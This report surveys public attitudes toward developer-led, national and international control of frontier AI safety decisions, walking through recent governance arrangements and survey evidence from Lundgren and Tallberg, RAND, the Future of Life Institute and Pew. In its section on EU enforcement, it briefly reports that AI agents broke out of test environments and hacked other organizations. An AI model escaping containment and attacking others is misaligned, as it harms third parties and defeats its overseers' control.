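# Public attitudes toward international, national and developer control of frontier AI safety decisions

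## Who makes frontier AI safety decisions, and how surveys ask about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each new system, someone must decide whether to train it, whether to release it and to whom, and whether to restrict, pause or withdraw it later. Such a choice is a safety decision if it is made because of the system's risks. Research on public attitudes asks who people want to make these decisions: the companies, their own government, an international body or independent experts. Few surveys ask this directly. Most ask about AI in general or about "regulation", so readers have to infer what the answers imply for the most powerful systems.

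One example of a safety decision is Anthropic's limited release of its new model Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners so they could strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks before a wider release, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It could instead have released the model to everyone at once, or to nobody. Who should choose among those options?

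### Three kinds of control, and three different jobs

Under developer-led control, the company makes the safety decision or writes the rules for it. Under national control, one country's government does so. Under international control, several countries, or a body they have set up, do so.

The European Union is a little hard to classify under these definitions. Its 27 member states set up the institutions that write and enforce its AI law, so EU control counts as international. But a person who reads "an international organization" in a questionnaire may well picture the United Nations, and respondents in Germany or Spain may see the EU as closer to their own national government.

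Each definition also covers either writing rules or making decisions, and surveys often don't distinguish between the two. Writing rules means setting terms for every case in advance, for instance that any model able to find unknown flaws in widely used software must pass an outside test before release. Making a particular decision means looking at one model's test results and approving or rejecting it. Operating the system is a third job, which means running the model, monitoring it and switching it off if it misbehaves. Most countries divide responsibility for medicines in this way. A legislature passes the law, a regulator approves each drug, and a company manufactures it.

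Different parties can do the three jobs in AI too. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, traces the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to the company's refusal to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. The developer had written limits on the model's use, and the customer wanted to use it without them. A person can consistently want an international body to write the rules, a national regulator to apply them and a private company to run the machines. If a survey asks that person who should "control" AI, they could truthfully name any of the three.

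### Who decides in December 2026

In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the companies make nearly all of these decisions themselves. The federal government can examine new models before release only with the developers' consent. Since May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had agreements that give a center in the Commerce Department this access. By then, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies for up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release. It therefore gives agencies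 no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming.

On September 29, 2026 the White House went further in the same direction. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then asks each company for four layers of checks:

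- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior in training and in use
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the company's own board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

The reports therefore go to the company's directors. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives them or can impose a sanction. The outside auditor adds a check by someone other than the developer but makes no decisions. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

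OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modeled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that a federal agency oversees the brokers' body but no such agency oversees the AI companies' version. Under the definitions above, this would still be developer-led control, though the companies would write the rules jointly instead of individually.

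In the United States, binding national control exists mainly in draft legislation. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December 4, several bills and drafts proposed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which of these ideas could become law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

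National control does not always mean more caution. Austin recounts that in September Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies if they tried to slow development down. A government can order a pause or forbid one, and a survey respondent who asks for "the government" to take charge may be thinking of only one of these.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers described here. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. If it then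 finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before taking that last step, it may open a dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers there legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

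European law sets the rules, but a developer does not need a license before release. The company decides whether to put the model on the market and runs it, and the Commission can intervene against that decision. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Those powers may soon face their first test. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations, the Commission asked both companies for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. As of December 4, a spokesperson would confirm only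 the requests for information.

Beyond the EU, international control consists of declarations and proposals. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call of November 9, 2026. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers state that no country, company or international organization can manage the risks alone, and they commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The declaration leaves the safety standards themselves to "competent national authorities", so much of the rule-writing remains with individual countries. It is also non-binding, as Global News stressed in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and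 Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. An article in IPS Journal describes a stronger proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries, which calls for mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency, not yet in existence, to oversee frontier AI.

### Why public attitudes matter

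Because so much is unsettled, what the public will accept matters in practice. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) argues that governance risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness if it ignores public views. People probably also comply more readily with an authority they accept. Public opinion also expands or limits what elected officials can do. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But public support isn't evidence that an institution would work well, since a majority may favor one that would turn out to be slow, ill-informed or easy to evade.

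Worry about AI does not indicate who people think should control it. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI has been developing too fast. Someone who agrees could want a treaty, an act of Congress or more restraint from the companies.

### Four ways to ask

Surveys that do ask about control use four main formats. The examples of the first three below come from the review by Dreksler and colleagues. The fieldwork for these examples dates from 2022 and 2023, well before the arrangements just described, so they show how the formats work, not what people think now.

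In the simplest format, people rate their trust in one institution at a time. In a May 2023 survey, 18% of British adults had confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, while 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. People can express distrust of every institution in this format, and often do, without having to say which one should still make the decisions.

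Some surveys ask people to pick one institution. In July 2023, American voters read arguments for international and for national regulation of AI and then stated a preference. International regulation got 41% and national regulation 24%, while about a third chose neither. This format ranks only the options listed, so respondents who would have left the matter to the companies had no obvious answer to choose. It also doesn't record second choices or how strongly people hold their preferences, so someone who slightly prefers one option counts the same as someone who strongly opposes the other.

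Other surveys let people choose several institutions or rate the role each should have. In a global survey from October 2022, 67% thought government and existing regulators should regulate AI applications, 67% thought an independent AI regulator should, and 64% thought industry should. Co-regulation, meaning a shared arrangement, had the most support at 70%. Reporting the industry figure alone would be accurate but misleading, because respondents could support other regulators as well. In an American survey from August 2023, 56% did not think companies should determine AI standards on their own, yet a majority wanted a moderate or major role for a range of actors, including companies. People can therefore want companies to be involved without wanting them to make the decision.

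Apart from confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, these questions all concern writing and enforcing regulations or standards. None asks who should decide whether a particular frontier model is released.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two proposals side by side and choose one. Each proposal has several features, such as who makes the decision, how long a safety review takes and what it costs, and a computer sets each feature at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can separate the effect of the decision-maker from the effects of delay and cost. They often report the result as a marginal mean, which is the share that respondents chose of all the proposals shown with a given feature.

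In a hypothetical survey, each of 900 people sees one pair of proposals for deciding whether a new frontier model may go on sale. Each of three possible decision-makers appears in 600 of the 1,800 proposals.

| Decision-maker in the proposal | Times shown | Times chosen | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | 600 | 348 | 348 ÷ 600 = 58% |
| National government | 600 | 312 | 312 ÷ 600 = 52% |
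| Developer | 600 | 240 | 240 ÷ 600 = 40% |

People choose exactly one proposal from every pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. The international body's marginal mean is above 50%, and the developer's is below it. Replacing the developer with the international body, with all other features randomized, raises a proposal's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points.

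The 58% is the share of the international body's appearances in which its proposal was chosen, not the share of people who prefer international control. Some respondents chose a proposal for its short delay and put up with the international body. In about a third of the pairs, both proposals name the same decision-maker, so one wins and one loses whatever people think, which moves every figure closer to 50%. Suppose that 200 of the international body's 600 appearances were in such pairs, with 100 wins. It then won 248 of the other 400, or 62%. Some researchers rule out matching pairs, which makes marginal means from different studies harder to compare. Respondents in this design must also choose one of the two proposals, so a person who finds both unacceptable still adds a vote to one of them.

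## The evidence that people prefer international control

A bad decision about a frontier model can harm people outside the country where it was made. If a company in California releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, a hospital in Nairobi is as exposed as one in Sacramento, though nobody in Kenya had a say in the release. Competition between countries makes this worse. If one country requires six months of safety testing and its neighbor requires none, developers have a reason to move. The stricter country then loses investment and talent, and its government comes under pressure to relax the rules. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the American policy research organization RAND, describe this as a "race to the bottom" and argue that developers would have less to gain from moving if many countries shared minimum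 standards.

Many ordinary people seem to reach a similar conclusion, whether or not they reason this way. Three recent studies, with different designs and sponsors, all found more support for an international option than for a purely national one. One asked who should write rules for AI, another who should run the most capable systems, and the third who should decide whether to build them. Together they are the best evidence that people prefer international control, and the evidence is respectable. But the preference is weak in the study that measured it most carefully, and neither the American nor the Chinese public shared it in that study.

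### Who should write the rules

The careful measurement comes from two Swedish political scientists. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 2,000 in each country. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A proposal had three features, each with two possible values:

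- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- its authors, who were either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, which was either national or international

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a seven-point scale. An introduction had defined national rules as those each country sets for itself and international rules as those many countries agree on. This modest definition of international control would cover a treaty or a worldwide industry code, but it does not suggest a world agency with inspectors. Respondents who chose the international proposal were not asking for a body run by the United Nations, an option that ranked low in an American poll by the group Navigator.

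Across all seven countries, aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Being international instead of national raised it by 2.9 points. Being written by technology firms instead of governments lowered it by 2.9 points.

These numbers slightly understate the preferences, because both proposals had the same level in about 43% of pairs. In the other pairs, respondents preferred an international proposal over a national one about 52.6% of the time. They preferred a safety proposal over an innovation proposal about 61% of the time.

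A lead of 53 to 47 is small. A proposal gained more from appearing first on the screen than from being international, since respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. This didn't bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions. The lead is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 3.8 points, and Lundgren and Tallberg registered their prediction before they saw the data. Inattention doesn't explain the lead either. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger among the 8,631 who passed.

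The preference for international control also grew as people worked through the tasks. Each respondent saw the workplace, policing and warfare blocks in random order, and the advantage of the international level was 2.8 points larger in the last block than in the first, rising from roughly 2 points to 5. The preference for governments over firms grew from about half a point at the start to around 4 points later on, while the preference for safety hardly changed. People seem to know straight away that they want safety, but form a view about who should provide it only as they go along. Alternatively, they may start reading the other rows only after choosing safety several times.

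On average, respondents who had to choose leaned toward international rules, but they would have supported national ones too. An international proposal scored only 0.06 points higher than a national one on the seven-point scale. Even the least popular combination averaged about 4.5, where 4 means neither support nor opposition.

### How much the level counts beside the goal

Lundgren and Tallberg's results give a predicted chance of being chosen for each of the eight possible proposals. A proposal for governments to promote innovation at the national level has a 43.74% chance. Changing the purpose to safety adds 12.51 percentage points, having firms write the rules subtracts 2.86, and making the rules international adds 2.92.

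| Purpose | Authors | Level | Predicted chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Governments | International | 43.74 + 12.51 + 2.92 = 59.2% |
| Safety | Firms | International | 43.74 + 12.51 − 2.86 + 2.92 = 56.3% |
| Safety | Governments | National | 43.74 + 12.51 = 56.3% |
| Safety | Firms | National | 43.74 + 12.51 − 2.86 = 53.4% |
| Innovation | Governments | International | 43.74 + 2.92 = 46.7% |
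| Innovation | Firms | International | 43.74 − 2.86 + 2.92 = 43.8% |
| Innovation | Governments | National | 43.7% |
| Innovation | Firms | National | 43.74 − 2.86 = 40.9% |

Each percentage is a proposal's chance of winning against another proposal drawn at random. The calculation assumes that the effects can be added together. Lundgren and Tallberg checked this assumption and found only small departures from it.

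All four safety proposals were more popular than all four innovation proposals. Safety rules written by firms at the national level (53.4%) did better than innovation rules agreed by governments internationally (46.7%), even though people preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. So the goal matters more to people than who governs. They would probably prefer a national regulator that they saw as protecting them to an international body that they saw as a way to speed AI up.

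The second and third rows are almost equal. Support rises about as much when control moves from the national to the international level as it falls when firms replace governments. An international safety code written by companies and a national safety law therefore attract about equal support, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the public trusts governments and distrusts business.

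Lundgren and Tallberg match the top row with the EU's AI Act and the bottom row with the American approach at the time, which relied on industry self-regulation and put innovation first. The accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 arguably belongs in the fourth row, since it calls for firms to check their own systems for safety. If so, its design is more popular than that of the policy before it, but not because of who is in charge.

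### Which publics want international rules

The results behind this average differ greatly between countries. The table below shows the change, in percentage points, in a proposal's chance of being chosen. Figures in parentheses are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of governments | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
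| South Africa | +14.2 | (+3.0) | +7.0 |
| India | (+3.0) | (−1.6) | +5.4 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | (+0.4) |
| China | (+1.3) | −10.5 | −4.0 |

The publics of five countries prefer international rules, Americans have no preference between international and national rules, and the Chinese prefer national ones. The general preference for rules aimed at safety over all others does not hold in China. Applying the same calculation to the Chinese figures gives national government rules aimed at innovation a 56.6% chance of being chosen, against 53.9% for safety rules agreed between governments.

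The United States sample was large enough to make an American preference as large as the British one very unlikely. About 2,000 respondents made nine choices each, and the confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.7 points. By contrast, American voters clearly favored international regulation in the July 2023 poll mentioned earlier. Those voters had first read arguments for both options, and they were polled more than two years before Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Either difference might explain the gap.

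People in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are less supportive of international control. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position, as other researchers have found for trade and environmental policy. Countries that are ahead give up more when they accept common rules, while countries that are behind gain some influence over technology they would otherwise have to accept as it is. This explanation fits South Africa and Brazil well, but it fits Britain, Germany and India less well, since all three also rank in the top ten of the AI index used in the study. They are still a long way behind the United States and China, however, so the difference may depend on being one of the two leaders.

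The American and Chinese results matter more than their weight in the average because most frontier developers are in these two countries, and a government can restrict a model far more easily if the developer is on its territory. If Brazilians and South Africans liked an international agreement but Americans and Chinese did not, most frontier safety decisions would still be made by whoever makes them now.

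The ranking of countries is also somewhat uncertain. The respondents came from online panels, which reach few people with little schooling in South Africa, India and the United Kingdom. To compensate, the survey firm gave some respondents in those countries more than 16 times the average weight. That makes the estimates less certain, and South Africa's effect could be between about 4 and 10 points. The experiment is probably better evidence that the preference exists in these countries than of where it is strongest.

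### Whether people are thinking about borders

If people want international rules because AI risks cross borders, they should want them most where the risks most clearly cross borders. At first sight they do, since the international level was worth 5.0 points for AI in warfare, 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg explain the difference this way. A police force that uses flawed facial recognition mostly harms people in its own country, while autonomous weapons are inherently a problem for other countries.

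The survey's wording may also explain the gap between warfare and policing. Before each block, respondents read a short text about the benefits and dangers of AI in that area. The text on warfare mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, while the texts on the workplace and policing mentioned lost jobs, bias and privacy but nothing international. Some people may have chosen international rules for warfare because they had just read that such rules exist. Their preference could still be sincere, but the gap would be weaker evidence that they had considered whether the problems cross borders.

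A better test in the same data gives only weak support to the idea that fear of what AI might do across borders drives the preference for international rules. If it did, people who see AI as risky should favor international rules more strongly than people who see it as an opportunity. They do want safety more, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that perceived risk had much less effect on the choice between national and international rules. General attitudes to other countries mattered more. Respondents who think their country should help solve global problems even if it loses some sovereignty clearly preferred the international level, while those who disagree showed almost no preference. Confidence in the United Nations made only a modest difference.

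Part of the apparent preference for international control of AI is probably a general liking for international cooperation, which people would also bring to a question about fisheries or pandemics. This means the preference may not depend on knowing much about AI, so it could survive changes in the technology. But it also means that a frightening AI incident would not necessarily raise support for a treaty, because it might only make people want more safety, from whichever authority offers it.

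How well these findings apply to frontier AI is uncertain. The questionnaire described AI as something that can guide self-driving cars, analyze medical data and automate manufacturing, then asked who should write rules for its use in workplaces, police forces and armies. It did not ask who should decide whether a company may train or release its most capable model. Warfare is the closest of the three areas to frontier AI, because mistakes there can be catastrophic and can hurt people abroad. Support for international rules was highest in that area, which is some evidence for a preference for international control, but Americans showed no clear preference for such rules and the Chinese strongly preferred national ones.

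### Who should run the systems

In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults through RAND's standing panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. They first asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave this the maximum score and 78% gave it at least a 6.

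The next question asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. They had to choose one answer from seven, in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

Managing and operating a system is a different job from regulating it. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they expected people to find it easier to think about who runs AI than about how institutions are designed. They also point to proposals that combine the two. One is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which member states would jointly fund and which could operate cutting-edge systems itself. Another is an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that would keep a list of approved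 operators and visit the sites where they train models. A respondent could easily want the second arrangement and not the first, but had no way to express that in answering the question.

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose a substantive option, more than half picked either the multinational or the public-private partnership, the two most popular choices. The US government and private firms each got moderate support.

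Only one of the two partnerships is international, so their combined share does not measure support for international control. A public-private partnership could consist of the US government and a few American companies, which is closer to a mixture of national and developer control. Neither option puts a single party in charge, and perhaps that is what attracted people. Some may also have misread "multinational partnership", since in everyday English a multinational is a large company with offices in many countries.

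Sargent and colleagues also examined how respondents' attitudes related to their answers. They used a multinomial logit regression, which compares the odds of choosing each option with the odds of choosing a reference answer, here "none of the above". For each extra point a respondent gave to the importance of monitoring, the odds of choosing the multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 1.23 times as high (coefficient 0.208; e^0.208 ≈ 1.23).

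Suppose that among people who rate monitoring at 5, 20 choose the multinational partnership for every 40 who choose "none of the above". Among otherwise similar people who rate it at 6, the figure would be about 25 for every 40, and among those who rate it at 10, about 57. The regression holds age, sex, income and attitudes to American and Chinese leadership constant, so differences in these don't explain the result.

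People who cared more about monitoring were also more likely to choose the US government, but the odds rose by a smaller factor, 1.12 per point. They were less likely to choose private firms, a foreign government or no oversight, and there was no detectable difference for public-private partnerships. This is probably RAND's strongest evidence for international control, because the monitoring question named the US government as an example of a responsible entity and mentioned no international one, yet the odds of choosing the multinational option rose at least as much as the odds of choosing the US government.

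By contrast, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.14 and of choosing private firms by about 1.11, with no detectable effect on the odds of choosing the multinational partnership. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that each point reduced the odds of choosing the multinational partnership over the US government by about 17%. The same person can therefore have one concern that makes them more likely to choose international control and another that makes them less likely to, and many Americans have both. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents in the same survey rated their concern about China leading in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

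An identical 72% gave at least a 6 to the importance of the United States leading in AI. Sargent and colleagues find it striking that the same public favored partnerships, but people can want their country to lead without wanting it to act alone. The regression supports this to some extent. People who thought American leadership important were more likely to choose the multinational partnership than "none of the above", though they were slightly more drawn to the US government. Research by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, similarly found that Americans favored US advancement in AI and that majorities favored developing it in cooperation with other countries.

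Majorities in Gallup's survey equally favored government regulation, testing by independent experts and collaboration among companies on shared rules, so the results don't show which of these people would put first. How strongly Americans want their country to lead in AI also depends on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% call it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Pew offered verbal categories rather than RAND's ten-point scale, so its lower figure doesn't show that this desire has weakened since RAND's survey.

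### What "none of the above" meant

How much RAND's survey supports international control depends on the people who rejected every option by choosing "none of the above". They must have made up more than a fifth of all respondents, because "none of the above" got more answers than either partnership, and the two partnerships together got more than half of the substantive answers.

Sargent and colleagues treat these answers as a lack of opinion. They think many Americans want oversight but haven't yet decided who should provide it. Some of the regression results fit this interpretation. People with household incomes under $25,000 were less likely than those with household incomes above $50,000 to choose either partnership over "none of the above". People who cared little about American leadership were also less likely to choose any of the other options, and RAND's earlier report found that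 such people tend to be less familiar with AI. These groups look like the people who usually skip survey questions because they don't have a view.

On the other hand, the question asked people whom they trusted most, so "none of the above" most naturally means that they didn't trust anyone on the list. The list had no "don't know" option, so it was impossible to tell the undecided from the distrustful. The answers about monitoring also count against reading all of these responses as indifference. Other things being equal, people who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose "none of the above" than private firms or no oversight, so many of those who chose it wanted someone other than the companies to oversee AI.

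A third possibility is that the list left out what they wanted. The question on monitoring had given a non-profit organization as its other example of a responsible entity, but the later question about whom respondents trusted did not include a non-profit, university or scientific body. Anyone who preferred such a body could only pick a second choice or reject the whole list.

The group probably contains all of these people, but the survey can't show in what proportions. It also doesn't justify leaving them out and saying that Americans prefer the partnerships. The partnerships would keep their lead if the undecided later split the same way as everyone else. But if the refusers distrust institutions in general, or want scientists in charge, a multinational partnership would start with a sizable group of skeptics.

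### Who should decide whether to build them

A few months later, another American survey did offer scientific bodies as an option, and they came first. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and so had an interest in the results. The sample was weighted to represent the national population, and the margin of error is plus or minus 2.2 points.

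The survey described two kinds of AI to respondents. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a scientific project from start to finish. Superhuman AI meant systems that far exceed the best humans at almost every mental task and can improve themselves. The Future of Life Institute's report on the results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives the question as who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". This is much closer to a frontier safety decision than anything in the other two studies, and it includes the choice not to build a system at all.

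For both kinds of AI, the top three answers were international scientific organizations, national government regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. The companies developing the technology came fourth. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), describes national agencies as "a very close second".

We can't tell from this survey whether people preferred "international scientific organizations" to "national government regulatory agencies" because the organizations are international or because they consist of scientists instead of officials. The survey had no option for an international body of governments, which is what most treaty proposals envisage, or for a national scientific academy.

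The word "scientific" may explain much of the support for international control. Independent scientific organizations, which were not described as international, came third. The two scientific options together had the support of around half of American adults. Respondents had also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which presents researchers as the people who understand the danger. The same descriptions identified companies as the technology's developers.

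However, when the survey asked whom people trust most for guidance on AI safety, international bodies were among the leading answers, alongside university researchers, even though this time the label didn't include "scientific". This suggests that neither the word "international" nor foreign involvement puts Americans off, although trusting a body's advice is weaker than wanting it to decide. One in five people trusted nobody. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, but also 26% among those who knew most about what current systems can do, so at least some of the refusals in surveys like RAND's probably reflect distrust rather than ignorance.

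Whom people wanted in charge also depended on how much they knew about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 current AI capabilities and divided them into groups with high, moderate and low knowledge. The high scorers, 24% of the sample, ranked international scientific organizations first and independent scientific organizations second for both expert-level and superhuman AI. The low scorers, 15%, ranked the companies first for both. The large middle group ranked international scientific organizations first and national agencies second for expert-level AI, but reversed that order for superhuman AI.

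## The evidence that people prefer their own government

National agencies ranked just behind international scientific organizations in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and people have good reasons to want their own government in charge.

Voters can remove their own government, but not the director of an international agency. If Washington lets a company release a model that then causes a disaster, Americans can punish the party responsible at the next election. Many voters seem to look to elections for this kind of accountability. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters call it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

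A government can also enforce its decisions. It has courts and inspectors, and it can fine a company or close a data center on its territory. Most international bodies have to rely on their members for enforcement, although the European Commission can impose fines itself.

Another problem is rivals, which for Americans mostly means China. If the United States kept to an agreement to slow frontier AI while China cheated or never signed, the United States would fall behind in a technology with military uses and couldn't catch up without breaking its word. A government that has kept the decision to itself can tighten the rules when it feels safe and loosen them when a rival gets close.

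Polls give each of these arguments some support, but less than the headlines suggest. Pollsters mostly asked whether people trust their government or want it to do more, not whether they would choose it over an international body.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The broadest evidence comes from a Pew Research Center survey of about 32,000 adults in 25 countries, conducted between January and April 2025 and reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Respondents rated their trust in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively" as a lot, some, not too much or none at all, or said they were not sure. Outside the United States, the questionnaire described AI as technology that learns human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, so few respondents can have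 been thinking of a frontier model that its developer is afraid to release.

In the median country, 55% of people had some or a lot of trust in their own country. The medians were 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

The results for individual countries are mixed, although people often take this finding to mean that most publics trust their own country most. The table covers ten countries, and its last column compares respondents' trust in their own country with their trust in the outside power they trusted most.

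| Country surveyed | Own country | EU | US | China | Own country's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% | +25 |
| Turkey | 60% | 36% | 23% | 32% | +24 |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% | +12 |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% | +9 |
| United States | 44% | 43% | n/a | 13% | +1 |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% | −1 |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | 34% | 31% | −6 |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% | −8 |
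| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% | −16 |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% | −33 |

People trusted their own country to regulate AI at least five points more than any outside power in only eight of the 25 countries: Australia, Canada, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Poland, South Africa and Turkey. In eleven others, including the United States, Britain and Germany, the gap was three points or less in either direction, which is too small to mean much with around 1,200 respondents in a typical country. People in the remaining six trusted an outside power more: Greeks, Italians and Spaniards put the EU first, Argentines put China first, and Kenyans and Nigerians trusted both the United States and China more than their own governments. Most people trust their own country to regulate AI, but in most countries they trust at least one outside power about as much or more.

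The EU is the only international body on Pew's list, so the answers from its member countries are especially useful. Of the nine that Pew surveyed, Poland was the only one where people clearly trusted their own government more than the EU. People in Greece, Italy and Spain tended to trust the EU more, and in the other five countries the two figures were within a point. Europeans apparently don't see an international regulator as a poor substitute for a national one. However, they answered more than a year before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and the EU has an elected parliament, which a new world agency for AI probably would not have.

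Pew Research Center (2026) asked 13,696 adults in 12 other places the same questions between February 8 and May 13, 2026. In half of these places, people trusted their own country more than any of the three outside powers. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, about eight in ten trusted their own country. The share was around 40% or lower in the three South American countries (Peru, Chile and Colombia) and in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. In Malaysia, Colombia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, about a quarter or more were unsure whether they trusted their own country.

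The outside powers ranked differently this time, with a median of 43% trusting China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. China ranked above the other two in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Singaporeans favored China and the EU, while Ghanaians, Peruvians and Colombians trusted the United States and China about equally. Chileans and Thais rated all three about the same. The Philippines was the only place where the United States ranked above both of the others.

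Median trust in China rose from 27% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, apparently overtaking everyone else, but most of that jump probably comes from Pew's choice of countries. The 2026 survey covered different countries, mostly middle-income ones, where people tend to like China more. In 2025, median trust in China was already 39% in the nine middle-income countries surveyed, against about 22% in the sixteen richer ones. The change for the United States is harder to judge. Its median was 50% in those nine middle-income countries in 2025, well above its 35% in 2026. That could be a real decline, or it could be because the later survey left out India, Kenya and Nigeria, where trust in the United States had been very high.

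Trust in outside powers matters because most of these countries can't really control frontier AI themselves. Peru can ban the sale of a model, but it can't stop a company in California or Beijing from training one. If every government controlled only the developers in its own territory, Peruvians would have to live with whatever the US and Chinese governments allowed. In both years, fewer than half of adults in the median country trusted either of those governments to regulate AI effectively.

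### Trust in a regulator follows liking for it

People are much more likely to trust a foreign power to regulate AI if they view it favorably. In Peru, 57% of people with a favorable view of China trust it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavorable view. Pew Research Center found the same pattern for all three powers in all 12 places.

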